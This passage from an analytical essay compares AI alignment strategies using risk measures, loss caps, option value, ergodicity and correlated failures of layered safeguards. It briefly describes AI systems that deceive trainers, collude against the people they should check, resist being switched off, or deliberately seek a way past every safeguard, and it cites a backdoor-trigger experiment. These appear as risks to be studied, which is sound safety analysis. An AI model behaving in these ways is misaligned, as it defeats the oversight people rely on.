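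Not knowing how widely outcomes vary is enough to make the average loss infinite. Suppose warming follows a normal distribution, but a forecaster has to estimate its standard deviation from a few observations. Allowing for the error in that estimate turns the forecast into a Student t distribution, which has a power-law tail. If the harm grows exponentially with warming, the expected harm is infinite, for the same reason that the entropic measure is infinite for fat tails. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected harm stays infinite for any finite number of them. Forecasters have even less data for predicting the size of an alignment catastrophe.

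Nordhaus accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distribution, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. In related work, Nordhaus attributes the infinite expected loss to a combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure. The expected loss is finite if losses have a maximum, and the number of people alive limits how many an accident can kill.

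The objection is correct about the infinity, because most measures of an alignment failure have an upper limit. For example, an evaluator who counts only deaths among people now alive can cap the loss at about 8 billion. But a finite expected loss can still depend almost entirely on the cap.

### How a cap can decide the ranking

Strategies D and E, also fictitious, show how much a cap can matter. D fails once in 10,000 uses, and the number of deaths per failure follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 0.5. E fails once in 100 uses, and its deaths follow a Pareto distribution with the same minimum but a tail index of 1. D fails far less often than E, but its failures are more likely to kill an enormous number of people.

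With a cap of c, the expected number of deaths in a failure is 2√c − 1 for D and 1 + log c for E, where log is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by the probability of failure gives the expected loss:

| Most deaths possible | D | E | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | D |
| 500,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 | about equal |
| 8 billion | 18 | 0.24 | E |
| No limit | infinite | infinite | neither |

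ES at 99% gives the same ranking, because the worst 1% of cases includes every failure of either strategy.

The cap of 10,000 deaths might represent a belief that people would always contain a failure before it spread further. Under that belief, D stochastically dominates E, because D is less likely than E to cause more than x deaths for every x below 10,000. Without the cap, each strategy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing more than 10,000 deaths, and D is more likely than E to exceed any higher number. VaR would rank D as riskier only at confidence levels above 99.9999%.

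If losses are capped at 8 billion deaths, about 84% of D's expected loss comes from failures that kill more than 800 million people. Such failures have a probability of about 3.5 in a billion. Two evaluators could agree on everything anyone is likely to observe about D and E and still rank them differently, because only one of them thinks a failure could kill everyone.

Raising the cap further widens the gap, because each hundredfold increase multiplies D's expected loss by ten and adds less than 0.05 to E's. If the count includes future people who would never be born, the cap could rise by many such steps.

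The cap matters much less if the two strategies have the same tail index. When losses after a failure follow the same distribution for both, the ratio of their expected losses equals the ratio of their failure probabilities, whatever the cap. An evaluator who doesn't know how large the worst case is can therefore still compare the strategies, if there is reason to think these distributions are the same.

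Cutting off the distribution at a fixed number is a crude way to impose a limit. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, whose work on pandemics is among the studies that Chen and Wang cite, use a smoother method for losses that look unbounded in the data but must have a maximum H. Leaving aside the minimum loss, they convert each recorded loss y into

z = −H log(1 − y/H).

For losses far below H, this changes almost nothing. With H at 8 billion, a loss of 1,000,000 becomes about 1,000,063. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity, so the analyst can fit an ordinary power law to z. Converting the fitted distribution back to y gives a loss that never exceeds H, so its mean is finite even if the mean of z is infinite.

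A bounded loss can produce data that suggest an infinite mean because the records contain only losses far below the limit, where y and z are nearly identical. With H at 8 billion, the method gives expected losses of about 16 for D and 0.23 for E, compared with 18 and 0.24 under the simple cap. How the distribution approaches the limit makes little difference here, but the value of H still matters greatly and has to come from outside the data.

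### When the expected value of the future is undefined

Many philosophers think the loss from extinction includes the value of everything that would have happened afterwards, which has no obvious upper limit. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined, which would be a worse problem than an infinite expected value.

An expectation is undefined when the gains and the losses both have infinite averages, because infinity minus infinity has no defined value. In the Pasadena game, a standard example, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses 2^n/n if n is even. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, and adding these terms in a different order can produce any total.

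Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of the distant future. Humanity spreads into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones. As the number of clusters grows, a disaster that destroys all of them becomes less likely, so there is a substantial probability of a very long future. The total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters survive, and could be positive or negative depending on whether life in them is good or bad. Wilkinson approximates the result with a distribution called the Aquila game, whose density falls like |v|^(−3/2) for large |v|, so both tails have an index of 0.5.

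The most obvious objection is that growth can't continue forever. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this, and that even a small chance that the model is right is enough. Mixing the Aquila game with any other prospect leaves the expectation undefined, however small the game's probability. That is a strong reply to anyone who merely doubts the model, but someone certain that total value has a limit can reject it. Their expectation would then be finite but would depend heavily on the limit, as D's does.

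ES does not solve the problem, because the bad half of the Aquila game has an infinite mean, which makes ES infinite for every option that leads to it. Wilkinson considers a utility function that flattens out for both very good and very bad outcomes, which makes expected utility finite. But flattening the bad side means caring less and less about each further increase in an enormous loss, while people who favour ES for its caution want to care more.

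Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory instead. One existing extension pairs outcomes at the same percentile of the two distributions, such as the two medians, and averages the differences. This works when one option is better by a fixed amount, but fails when the options differ in their probability of extinction, because the average difference is then undefined too.

The proposed solution, Invariant Value Theory, first ignores a small probability ε at each end of the distributions. Written in terms of losses, strategy X is at least as good as Y if

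the limit, as ε goes to 0, of the integral of VaR_u(Y) − VaR_u(X) over u from ε to 1 − ε

is zero or more. When both expected losses are finite, this gives the same ranking as expected loss. For a distribution symmetric around some value, the two ends cancel and the option is worth exactly that value, so the Aquila game is worth 0.

The theory can also rank D and E without a cap. As ε shrinks, D's part of the integral grows like 1/ε, while E's part grows only like log(1/ε), so E ranks higher. E would still rank higher even if D failed only once in 10^30 uses. Whether a chance that small should count for so much is part of a wider dispute about tiny probabilities of huge losses.

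The same feature affects the value of preventing extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction is worth nothing if the future is exactly as likely to be bad as good, but if the future is even slightly more likely to be good, any reduction is worth more than any finite present benefit. On that view, no finite safety tax would be too high, provided the safer strategy did not also make the surviving future worse. Wilkinson finds this surprising but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has the same consequence.

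The first of two main objections to Invariant Value Theory is that it seems arbitrary to cut the same probability from each end, since cutting twice as much from one end could give a different answer. Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts give symmetric prospects the value at their centre. This seems right, although real prospects are unlikely to be symmetric.

The second objection is that the extended theory violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which is better. Wilkinson cites results showing that no theory can satisfy Independence here without violating some other plausible condition. Even so, an evaluator who compares two strategies could rank them differently after adding the same unrelated possibility to both. Wilkinson also admits that this theory might fail under more complicated models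 of the future.

### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

The philosopher Christian Tarsney offers a way to compare options without calculating an expectation. It starts from the rule that one should reject an option only if another stochastically dominates it. This rule does not rank A and C when the strategies are considered in isolation.

But if what matters is the total value in the world, then that total includes not only a strategy's loss but also many things that the choice of strategy cannot affect, such as whatever happens in distant galaxies. We are uncertain how much value those things add up to, and Tarsney argues that with enough of this uncertainty, the total under one strategy can dominate the total under another even though neither strategy dominates on its own.

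Suppose the background loss is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size exceeds x with probability e^(−x/s), where s is 1,000,000. Without the background loss, A has a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000 and C has none. With the background loss included, the chance that the total loss exceeds 1,000,000 is about 18.427% under A and 18.431% under C. The chance of exceeding any other level is also smaller under A, so A dominates C.

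This happens because the background spreads each possible loss over a very wide range. If the background's probability density hardly changes over a distance of 1,000,000, a strategy shifts the chance of exceeding any given total roughly in proportion to its expected loss. A's expected loss is about 1,100 and C's is 2,000, so A is less likely to exceed any given total. The background can have an infinite or undefined mean, because dominance compares only probabilities. Tarsney's approach can therefore work in a world like Wilkinson's, where expected value theory on its own cannot rank anything.

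The argument depends on several conditions:

- **The background must be independent of the choice.** If one strategy tends to fail in the worlds where the background is already bad, the calculation changes.
- **Its tails must be fat enough.** An exponential tail suffices, and so does a power law. A normal distribution does not, however wide, because its density eventually falls so fast that A's catastrophe again makes an extreme total more likely than C's loss does.
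- **It must extend far in both directions.** If the background loss could never be below zero, only C could produce a total below 100, so A could not dominate.
- **It must be wide enough compared with the stakes.** In this example A stops dominating C once s falls below about 840,000, not far short of the catastrophe itself.

The last condition limits the argument when probabilities are tiny. If a strategy has a one in a trillion chance of a loss far larger than the background's scale, that chance can prevent the strategy from dominating a rival with a higher expected loss. The rule then permits either choice. Some will see this as an advantage over expected value theory, since very unlikely outcomes no longer determine every decision.

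It is doubtful that the conditions hold for extinction. Most of the uncertainty about the value of the future concerns what humanity and its descendants will do, and extinction would remove that uncertainty. The background can include only value that survives human extinction or exists elsewhere, and that value would have to vary on a scale comparable to everything humanity might achieve. A developer who counts only the harm its own system causes has no background to add, so it cannot rank A against C.

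## How do irreversibility and repeated exposure change the ranking?

The figures for A, B and C so far cover one period of use. A developer usually runs a system for years and then replaces it with a similar one, so it faces the same small chance of catastrophe repeatedly. If that chance is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

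Suppose the probabilities for A and B are annual, ordinary losses add up from year to year, and the catastrophe is extinction, which brings the total loss to 1,000,000 whenever it happens.

| Years of use | Chance of catastrophe, A | Chance of catastrophe, B | 99% VaR of A | 99% VaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 11 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
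| 100 | 9.5% | 33% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

VaR ranks B as safer over one or two years, A as safer over three to ten, and the two as equal over 11 or more. These changes in ranking come entirely from the length of the period evaluated. ES at 99% ranks A as safer over every period up to ten years, but it also ranks them equal after that, because the catastrophe then makes up all of the worst 1% of outcomes for both.

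Expected loss holds up better. Over a century it is about 104,000 for A, 200,000 for C and 331,000 for B, which gives the same ranking as a single year. Over four centuries, however, C's expected loss reaches 800,000 and B ranks slightly better, even though B by then has an 80% chance of having caused extinction. This happens because C's failures keep adding to its loss, while extinction can happen only once and is counted as no worse than fifty of those failures.

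An early extinction takes away more years than a late one, so it is a mistake to assign both the same loss. An evaluator can instead count the years directly, valuing each year of survival at v before ordinary losses. The expected number of years completed before a catastrophe is (1 − p)/p, which is 999 for A and 249 for B. A's future is worth 999(v − 100) and B's is worth 249(v − 10), so A is better whenever v is above about 130. C never causes extinction, so if nothing else does either, it beats both whenever v is above its average yearly loss of 2,000.

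If other dangers, such as rival developers' systems, add a 1% chance of extinction each year, the expected number of years is about 90 under A, 71 under B and 99 under C. A then beats B only if v is above about 430, and C beats A only if v is above about 21,000. A developer therefore gains less from giving up everyday performance to make its own system safer when the other dangers are greater.

The century figures also depend heavily on the annual risks being independent and constant. A's 0.1% might instead be the chance that the strategy has a fatal flaw that causes a catastrophe either in the first year or never. The chance of catastrophe over a century would then still be 0.1%. Or the annual risk might fall as developers learn. Catastrophe would then be certain eventually only if the annual chances had an infinite sum. If the risk fell by 1% a year, the chance of ever having a catastrophe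 would be about 9.5% for A and 33% for B. If it fell to half its initial level in the second year, a third in the third and so on, the sum would be infinite, so catastrophe would still be certain.

### Preferences that reverse without any surprise

A developer who reassesses a system every year needs this year's ranking to agree with next year's. A risk measure is time consistent if any option that is certain to look riskier than another next year also looks riskier now. ES is not time consistent.

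A small example at the 50% level shows the problem. Tomorrow the world will be in state U or state D, with equal probability. In U the four equally likely losses are 10, −10, −20 and −20. In D the loss is 0.

- **Tomorrow, in U:** the worst half of cases is 10 and −10, so ES is 0.
- **Tomorrow, in D:** ES is 0.
- **Today:** the loss of 10 has a probability of 1/8, and zeros from state D fill the remaining 3/8 of the worst half. ES is (1/8 × 10)/(1/2) = 2.5.

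If the developer chooses today between this gamble and a sure loss of 1, they take the sure loss because it has the lower ES. They already know that tomorrow they will prefer the gamble, whichever state has occurred.

The reversal does not depend on the unusually low confidence level. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives an example at 99%, stated in values rather than losses. A position's average value over its worst 1% of cases is 0.625 when measured today, but will be 1 when measured tomorrow, whichever of two possible states occurs.

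They trace the problem to the set of probability distributions that defines ES. At the 50% level, an evaluator may at most double the probability of any event. Someone who doubles the probability of U today, and then doubles the probability of the loss of 10 once in U, has multiplied the overall probability of that loss by four, which no distribution in today's set does. A coherent measure is time consistent only if its set contains every distribution that can be built from its members in this way.

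This inconsistency matters when a company approves training, then internal use, then release, because a later decision can contradict an earlier one. It matters little for a choice made once and never revisited. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011), inconsistency also rules out dynamic programming, the usual way of planning a sequence of decisions by solving the last one first and working back.

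### Nested measures

The standard fix is to apply the measure one step at a time, starting with the last period. With two periods, the evaluator calculates ES in each of tomorrow's possible states, treats the results as losses, and calculates their ES today. In the example, ES is 0 in both of tomorrow's states, so this nested ES is also 0 and the developer rejects the sure loss of 1 on both days. Every time-consistent measure can be built from one-step measures in this way.

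A nested ES is harder to interpret because it is an average of averages and doesn't correspond to a fixed share of the final outcomes. Iancu and colleagues report that managers they spoke to suspected such figures were "overly conservative", because the caution applied at each stage compounds.

Nested ES, which applies ES at each period in turn, can greatly inflate measured risk. Suppose a test at the end of the first period has a 1% chance of flagging strategy A as dangerous. If flagged, A has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe in the second period, and otherwise it has none. The overall chance is still 0.1%, so A's ordinary 99% ES is still 100,090. But its ES after a flag is 1,000,000, and the flagged cases are exactly the worst 1% as assessed today, so its nested ES is also 1,000,000. Nested ES in effect raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 100%. If nobody can act on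 the test, A's measured risk has risen tenfold only because bad news would arrive earlier. This would give a developer judged by nested ES a reason not to test.

Nesting does not always add caution, however. If A runs for ten years with an independent 0.1% risk each year, the ordinary 99% ES of the total is about 995,500. Nested ES multiplies each year's risk by 100, to 10%, which leaves a 35% chance of surviving the decade and gives about 652,000. Iancu and colleagues likewise found that applying the same measure repeatedly need not give a higher figure than applying it once. Which figure is higher depends on when information arrives.

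Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, treat this dependence on timing as reasonable, because two risks with the same final distribution can be quite different if one becomes known early and the other late. They prove that, with as few as two periods, any time-consistent measure that depends only on the final distribution and gives every possible loss a positive risk must be of the entropic type.

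The entropic measure passes because it depends on E[e^(γX)], and today's value of that expectation is the average of its possible values tomorrow. The measure's two limits, expected loss and the worst case, are the only coherent measures that pass. An evaluator who wants a coherent measure that depends only on final outcomes and never reverses a ranking therefore has to choose between those two, and the worst case does not distinguish A from B.

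The other option is to give up coherence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, adopts the entropic risk measure because it is time-consistent. This measure is less attractive for extinction risk because its ranking of strategies changes with the unit of loss unless γ is adjusted, and because it is infinite for fat-tailed losses.

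### The value of being able to stop

Now suppose the developer can switch to strategy C if the test flags a danger. The test has a 1% chance of flagging a danger under A and a 4% chance under B. If the developer continues with either strategy after a flag, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. For simplicity, the test is free and never misses a danger, and all losses fall in the second period.

| Strategy | Expected loss, no switching | Expected loss, switching | 99% ES, no switching | 99% ES, switching |
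|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 119 | 100,090 | 2,090 |
| B | 4,010 | 90 | 400,006 | 8,006 |
| C | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

For A, the expected loss with switching is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 119. Both A and B now beat C by either measure. B has the lowest expected loss because, with a perfect warning, its low everyday loss outweighs its frequent flags. A single-period measure that treats each strategy as a permanent commitment does not capture these changes in the ranking.

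The idea comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry in the same year considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it is. Developing it now settles the matter for good, while preserving it leaves both choices open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the value of keeping the choice open has the same form as the value of a firm's option to postpone an investment. Written for losses, where X and Y are the expected losses of two courses of action once the news is in, it is

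min(E[X], E[Y]) − E[min(X, Y)].

This cannot be negative, because choosing the better course in each state is at least as good as choosing one course for all of them. For A and C it is about 1,100 − 119 = 981. It does not depend on risk aversion, so an evaluator who uses plain expected loss should count it in full.

Option value requires a chance to learn something and the freedom to act on it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay has no benefit if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding when to adopt AI, cites three further conditions from research on business strategy: a credible right to take the option, a limited downside, and a real decision to make later.

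An alignment strategy can fail all three conditions. A company may be unwilling to withdraw a profitable system, or the system may resist being switched off. The downside is not limited if the catastrophe can happen during the trial. And there is no chance to decide later if the first sign of trouble is the catastrophe.

If the test warns of only half of A's catastrophes, A's expected loss with switching is about 610, still well below C's 2,000, but its 99% ES is about 51,000, more than twice C's. A's ES is lower than C's only if the test warns of more than about 82% of the catastrophes. A developer who counts on being able to pull back should therefore be asked how often such failures would be preceded by a warning.

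Waiting can be irreversible as well. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where money spent on control can't be recovered, but delay permanently loses the chance to prevent the warming that happens in the meantime. A developer who delays may likewise let a rival with a worse strategy get ahead. The chapter also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about how to value the forest. Option value may well matter less than ordinary valuation questions in alignment too, when warnings are poor.

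In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study who should control how fast a technology is scaled up. In their model, a firm learns whether a technology is good or dangerous by scaling it up or by letting time pass, but cannot scale it back down. The firm cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping the scale at each date and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

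Intuitively, a firm that goes slower than the cap has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile, and society would want the slower pace too because it has more to lose. If there are finitely many possible scales, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would still be willing to carry out later. The result supports staged deployment, but it is based on maximising society's expected payoff and gives no figure for the cap. To set the cap, a regulator still has to specify how bad the dangerous case would be.

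### Averages over possible worlds and the risk of ruin

Some critics think irreversibility undermines averaging altogether. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, the physicist Ole Peters distinguishes an average over many possible outcomes from an average over time, and calls a quantity ergodic if the two are equal. For a process that can end in ruin, they usually are not.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) illustrates this with a coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while the median gambler has half a percent of it left and only about 14% of gamblers are ahead. The average is high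 because a few gamblers win enormous amounts, and a single gambler cannot share in their winnings. Peters and Adamou conclude that people should maximise the long-term growth of their wealth instead of its expected value.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply similar reasoning to humanity. A one in 10,000 risk of ruin may seem reasonable to take once, but the same argument would justify taking it again, and after 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63%. They call ruin an absorbing barrier, a state with no way back. Extinction is such a state because nobody would be left to rebuild, whereas a bank can rebuild its reserves after a bad year. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. On this measure, permanent destruction is infinitely harmful, so no finite benefit can outweigh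 even a tiny chance of it. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes to take them.

Both arguments give a reason to avoid ruin but no way to rank strategies that all risk it. If extinction is infinitely bad, A and B are equally bad, even though one is four times as likely to cause it. Under the growth rule, the better process is the one almost certain to be ahead after a long enough time, but by then both A and B have almost certainly ended in extinction. Taleb and colleagues accept that some natural risks are practically zero, since the earth has survived billions of years of them, but no alignment strategy has a record like that.

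Expected-utility theorists reply that their theory never needed the averages to be equal. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility ranks probability distributions over outcomes and doesn't require anyone to experience the average. For a repeated gamble, one applies the theory to the final outcome of the whole sequence, not to each round as if it were the last. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, adds that economists use a utility function because people care about risk as well as the average gain. A utility function that assigns a large enough loss to ruin will reject the coin toss, or a strategy like B.

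Doctor and colleagues also offer a counterexample to the growth rule. A person with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a one in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. The second leaves the person with $10 million in more than 99.9% of cases, yet the first has the higher average growth rate. A defender of the rule can answer that it applies to the long run, not to three rounds. But for strategy A the long run is about a thousand years, and most evaluators care about what happens before then.

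*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) shows that, in a standard investment problem, maximising long-run growth gives the same answer as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, which is one of many that economists use. Peters and Adamou do not really dispute this. They show that the two approaches agree more generally whenever the utility function turns the given kind of wealth process into an ergodic one, and argue that a person's circumstances should therefore determine the utility function. The disagreement is more about where the utility function comes from than about the mathematics.

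The economists' reply seems right for ranking alignment strategies, provided the evaluator looks at the whole period of use and counts the years that extinction would take away. The critics are right to object to evaluating A and B one year at a time with a fixed loss for extinction, because that method does neither. But under expected-utility theory the evaluator can put any value on those years, and the ranking can depend on it. With a 1% yearly risk from other sources, an evaluator will choose B if they value a year of survival at 400 and A if they value it at 500.

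## How should strategies be compared when they are used together?

A developer can combine strategies such as A and B, for example by training a model with one method and monitoring it with another. The value of each strategy then depends on how much its failures overlap with those of the others.

### Separate systems and shared safeguards

Subadditivity covers the case where a developer uses A on one system and B on another, so the losses of the two systems add up. But if A and B protect the same system and either can prevent the catastrophe alone, the catastrophe happens only if both fail at once.

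Separate failure probabilities give little information about how often two strategies fail together. If A fails 0.1% of the time and B fails 0.4%, the chance that both fail could be anything from zero to 0.1%. No risk measure applied to A and B separately can narrow that range, because neither loss distribution includes how often the failures coincide.

| How A and B combine | Catastrophe if failures are independent | Catastrophe if A fails only when B does |
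|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, either can cause it | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Safeguards on one system, both must fail | 0.0004% | 0.1% |

Overlapping failures slightly reduce the danger from separate systems, but for safeguards on the same system they make the catastrophe 250 times as likely.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several redundant protections. Dung and Mai illustrate its appeal with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

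To find out where alignment techniques stand between these extremes, they examine seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Deception:** systems learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
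- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** systems carry over the lessons of alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

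In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judges a model's answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that AIs can solve, then trains stronger AIs on the results.

| Technique | Vulnerable to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | all except safety tax and collusion | |
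| AI feedback | all except safety tax | |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | all except safety tax | |
| Debate | all except deception and safety tax | safety tax |
| Representation engineering | deception, generalisation | |
| Iterated amplification | safety tax, generalisation | |
| Scientist AI | safety tax | capability jumps, collusion |

The techniques that fit easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all their failure modes, so using all three protects little more than using one. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

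Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI and representation engineering have no failure mode in common, even if every unclear entry counts as a failure. But developers may not be able to combine them, because Scientist AI requires a different way of building the system. Scientist AI might instead serve as a separate check on a conventional AI agent.

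Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their judgements look fragile. For example, they write in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as vulnerable to neither. Counting shared failure modes also doesn't measure how likely two techniques are to fail together. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and if that is the most likely of the seven failure modes, two techniques that share only that one could still often fail together.

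The safety tax differs from the other conditions because it prevents developers from adopting a technique rather than causing the technique to fail in use. An evaluator comparing strategies that a developer has already agreed to adopt can ignore this condition and count the tax as an ordinary loss.

### A small shared cause

Most real safeguards probably fall somewhere between full independence and perfect correlation. Take two that each fail 1% of the time, and suppose that 5% of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats both. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.05%, and each safeguard also fails separately with a probability of 0.95%. The chance that both fail is about

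0.0005 + 0.0095² = 0.00059,

or 0.059%. Under independence it would be 0.01%. The shared cause makes joint failure about six times as likely and accounts for 85% of it, even though the correlation between the two safeguards' failures is only about 0.05. Expected loss and 99% ES are both proportional to the chance of an all-or-nothing catastrophe this rare, so an evaluator who wrongly assumed independence would make both about six times too low.

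Reliability engineers call the 5% a beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to model failures with a shared cause in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher for components that share their environment, design or maintenance.

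A third safeguard with the same failure rate and the same shared cause would reduce the chance of joint failure only from 0.059% to 0.050%. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered safeguards on generative AI, shows more generally that extra layers cannot bring the certified chance of joint failure below the probability of the common cause. But a third safeguard that fails half the time, for unrelated reasons, would halve the chance of joint failure to 0.030%.

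*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that rely on different physical measurements, technologies or power sources. It warns that even a highly reliable barrier may add less than expected if it shares a dominant cause of failure with another layer.

### How often do AI systems make the same mistakes?

A beta factor of 5% may be too optimistic for safeguards built from similar AI models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding agents running 23 models. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed a screening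 test, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When both programs in a pair had some failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents, so changing the agent helped only a little.

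Combining three programs by majority vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program contributes 218 of that 387 average, and the other 47 programs average about 173 failures each. Voting was good at overruling this outlier but much less effective at removing errors the programs shared. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical faulty program.

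*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a broader test by Nogueira and colleagues, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate or came from the same developer, so improving each model may not make the errors of a group more diverse.

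Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, and on several benchmarks the reduction was less than one.

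These tests involve unintentional mistakes, but a misaligned system might deliberately look for a way past every safeguard at once. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) accepts that a sufficiently powerful system might succeed, which would push the correlation towards 1, but replies that the system would not know exactly which defences people had in place. That is a reason to keep some safeguards secret, though a weaker one if the system helps to build or run them.

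### Ranking a strategy by what it adds

If a developer already has a set of strategies, the natural way to rank a candidate is by how much it lowers the risk of the whole set:

value of adding X = ρ(set) − ρ(set with X).

The risk measure ρ can be expected loss, ES or any other measure that gives finite values. When a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, its probability with X included is

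P(set fails) × P(X fails, given that the set has failed).

X's overall failure rate does not appear in this formula. What matters is how X performs in the cases that defeat everything else.

Suppose a developer uses strategy A and can add only one more. Strategy F fails 1% of the time and adds 50 to the ordinary loss. Strategy G fails 20% of the time and adds 150. Considered alone, F stochastically dominates G, so every monotone, law-invariant measure ranks F at least as safe. But F relies on the same human judgements as A and fails in half the cases where A fails, while G's failures are independent of A's.

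| Strategies in use | Ordinary loss | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1% | 1,100 | 100,090 |
| A and F | 150 | 0.05% | 650 | 50,143 |
| A and G | 250 | 0.02% | 450 | 20,245 |

G is the better addition by both measures, even though it costs more and is 20 times as likely to fail. On expected loss, it remains better as long as it fails in fewer than 40% of the cases where A fails. Dung and Mai similarly think research funding should often favour techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as the rest.

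The rule ranks additions to a particular set, so the order can change whenever the set does. It also gives odd results when used to decide what to remove. If two safeguards are exact duplicates, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears worthless, but removing both could be disastrous.

Adding the best candidate at each step can also miss the best combination. Suppose there are six equally likely causes of catastrophe. Strategy X stops causes 1 to 4, Y stops 1, 2 and 5, and Z stops 3, 4 and 6. A developer who starts with X, the best single strategy, can stop only five causes by adding either Y or Z, but Y and Z together stop all six. When there are only a few candidates, comparing whole combinations is safer.

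### Measuring dependence

Comparing strategies that are used together requires an estimate of how often their safeguards fail together, and data on joint failures is scarce even in mature industries. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually have a very large amount of data on single failures but much less on joint failures. They therefore estimate a component's failure rate separately from the share of failures that involve several components.

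The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of joint failures at power plants. Analysts read incident reports and record a common-cause failure when two or more components in the same system fail or deteriorate within a short period because of a shared cause. They also count partial failures, with less weight, so that they can learn from near misses as well as complete breakdowns.

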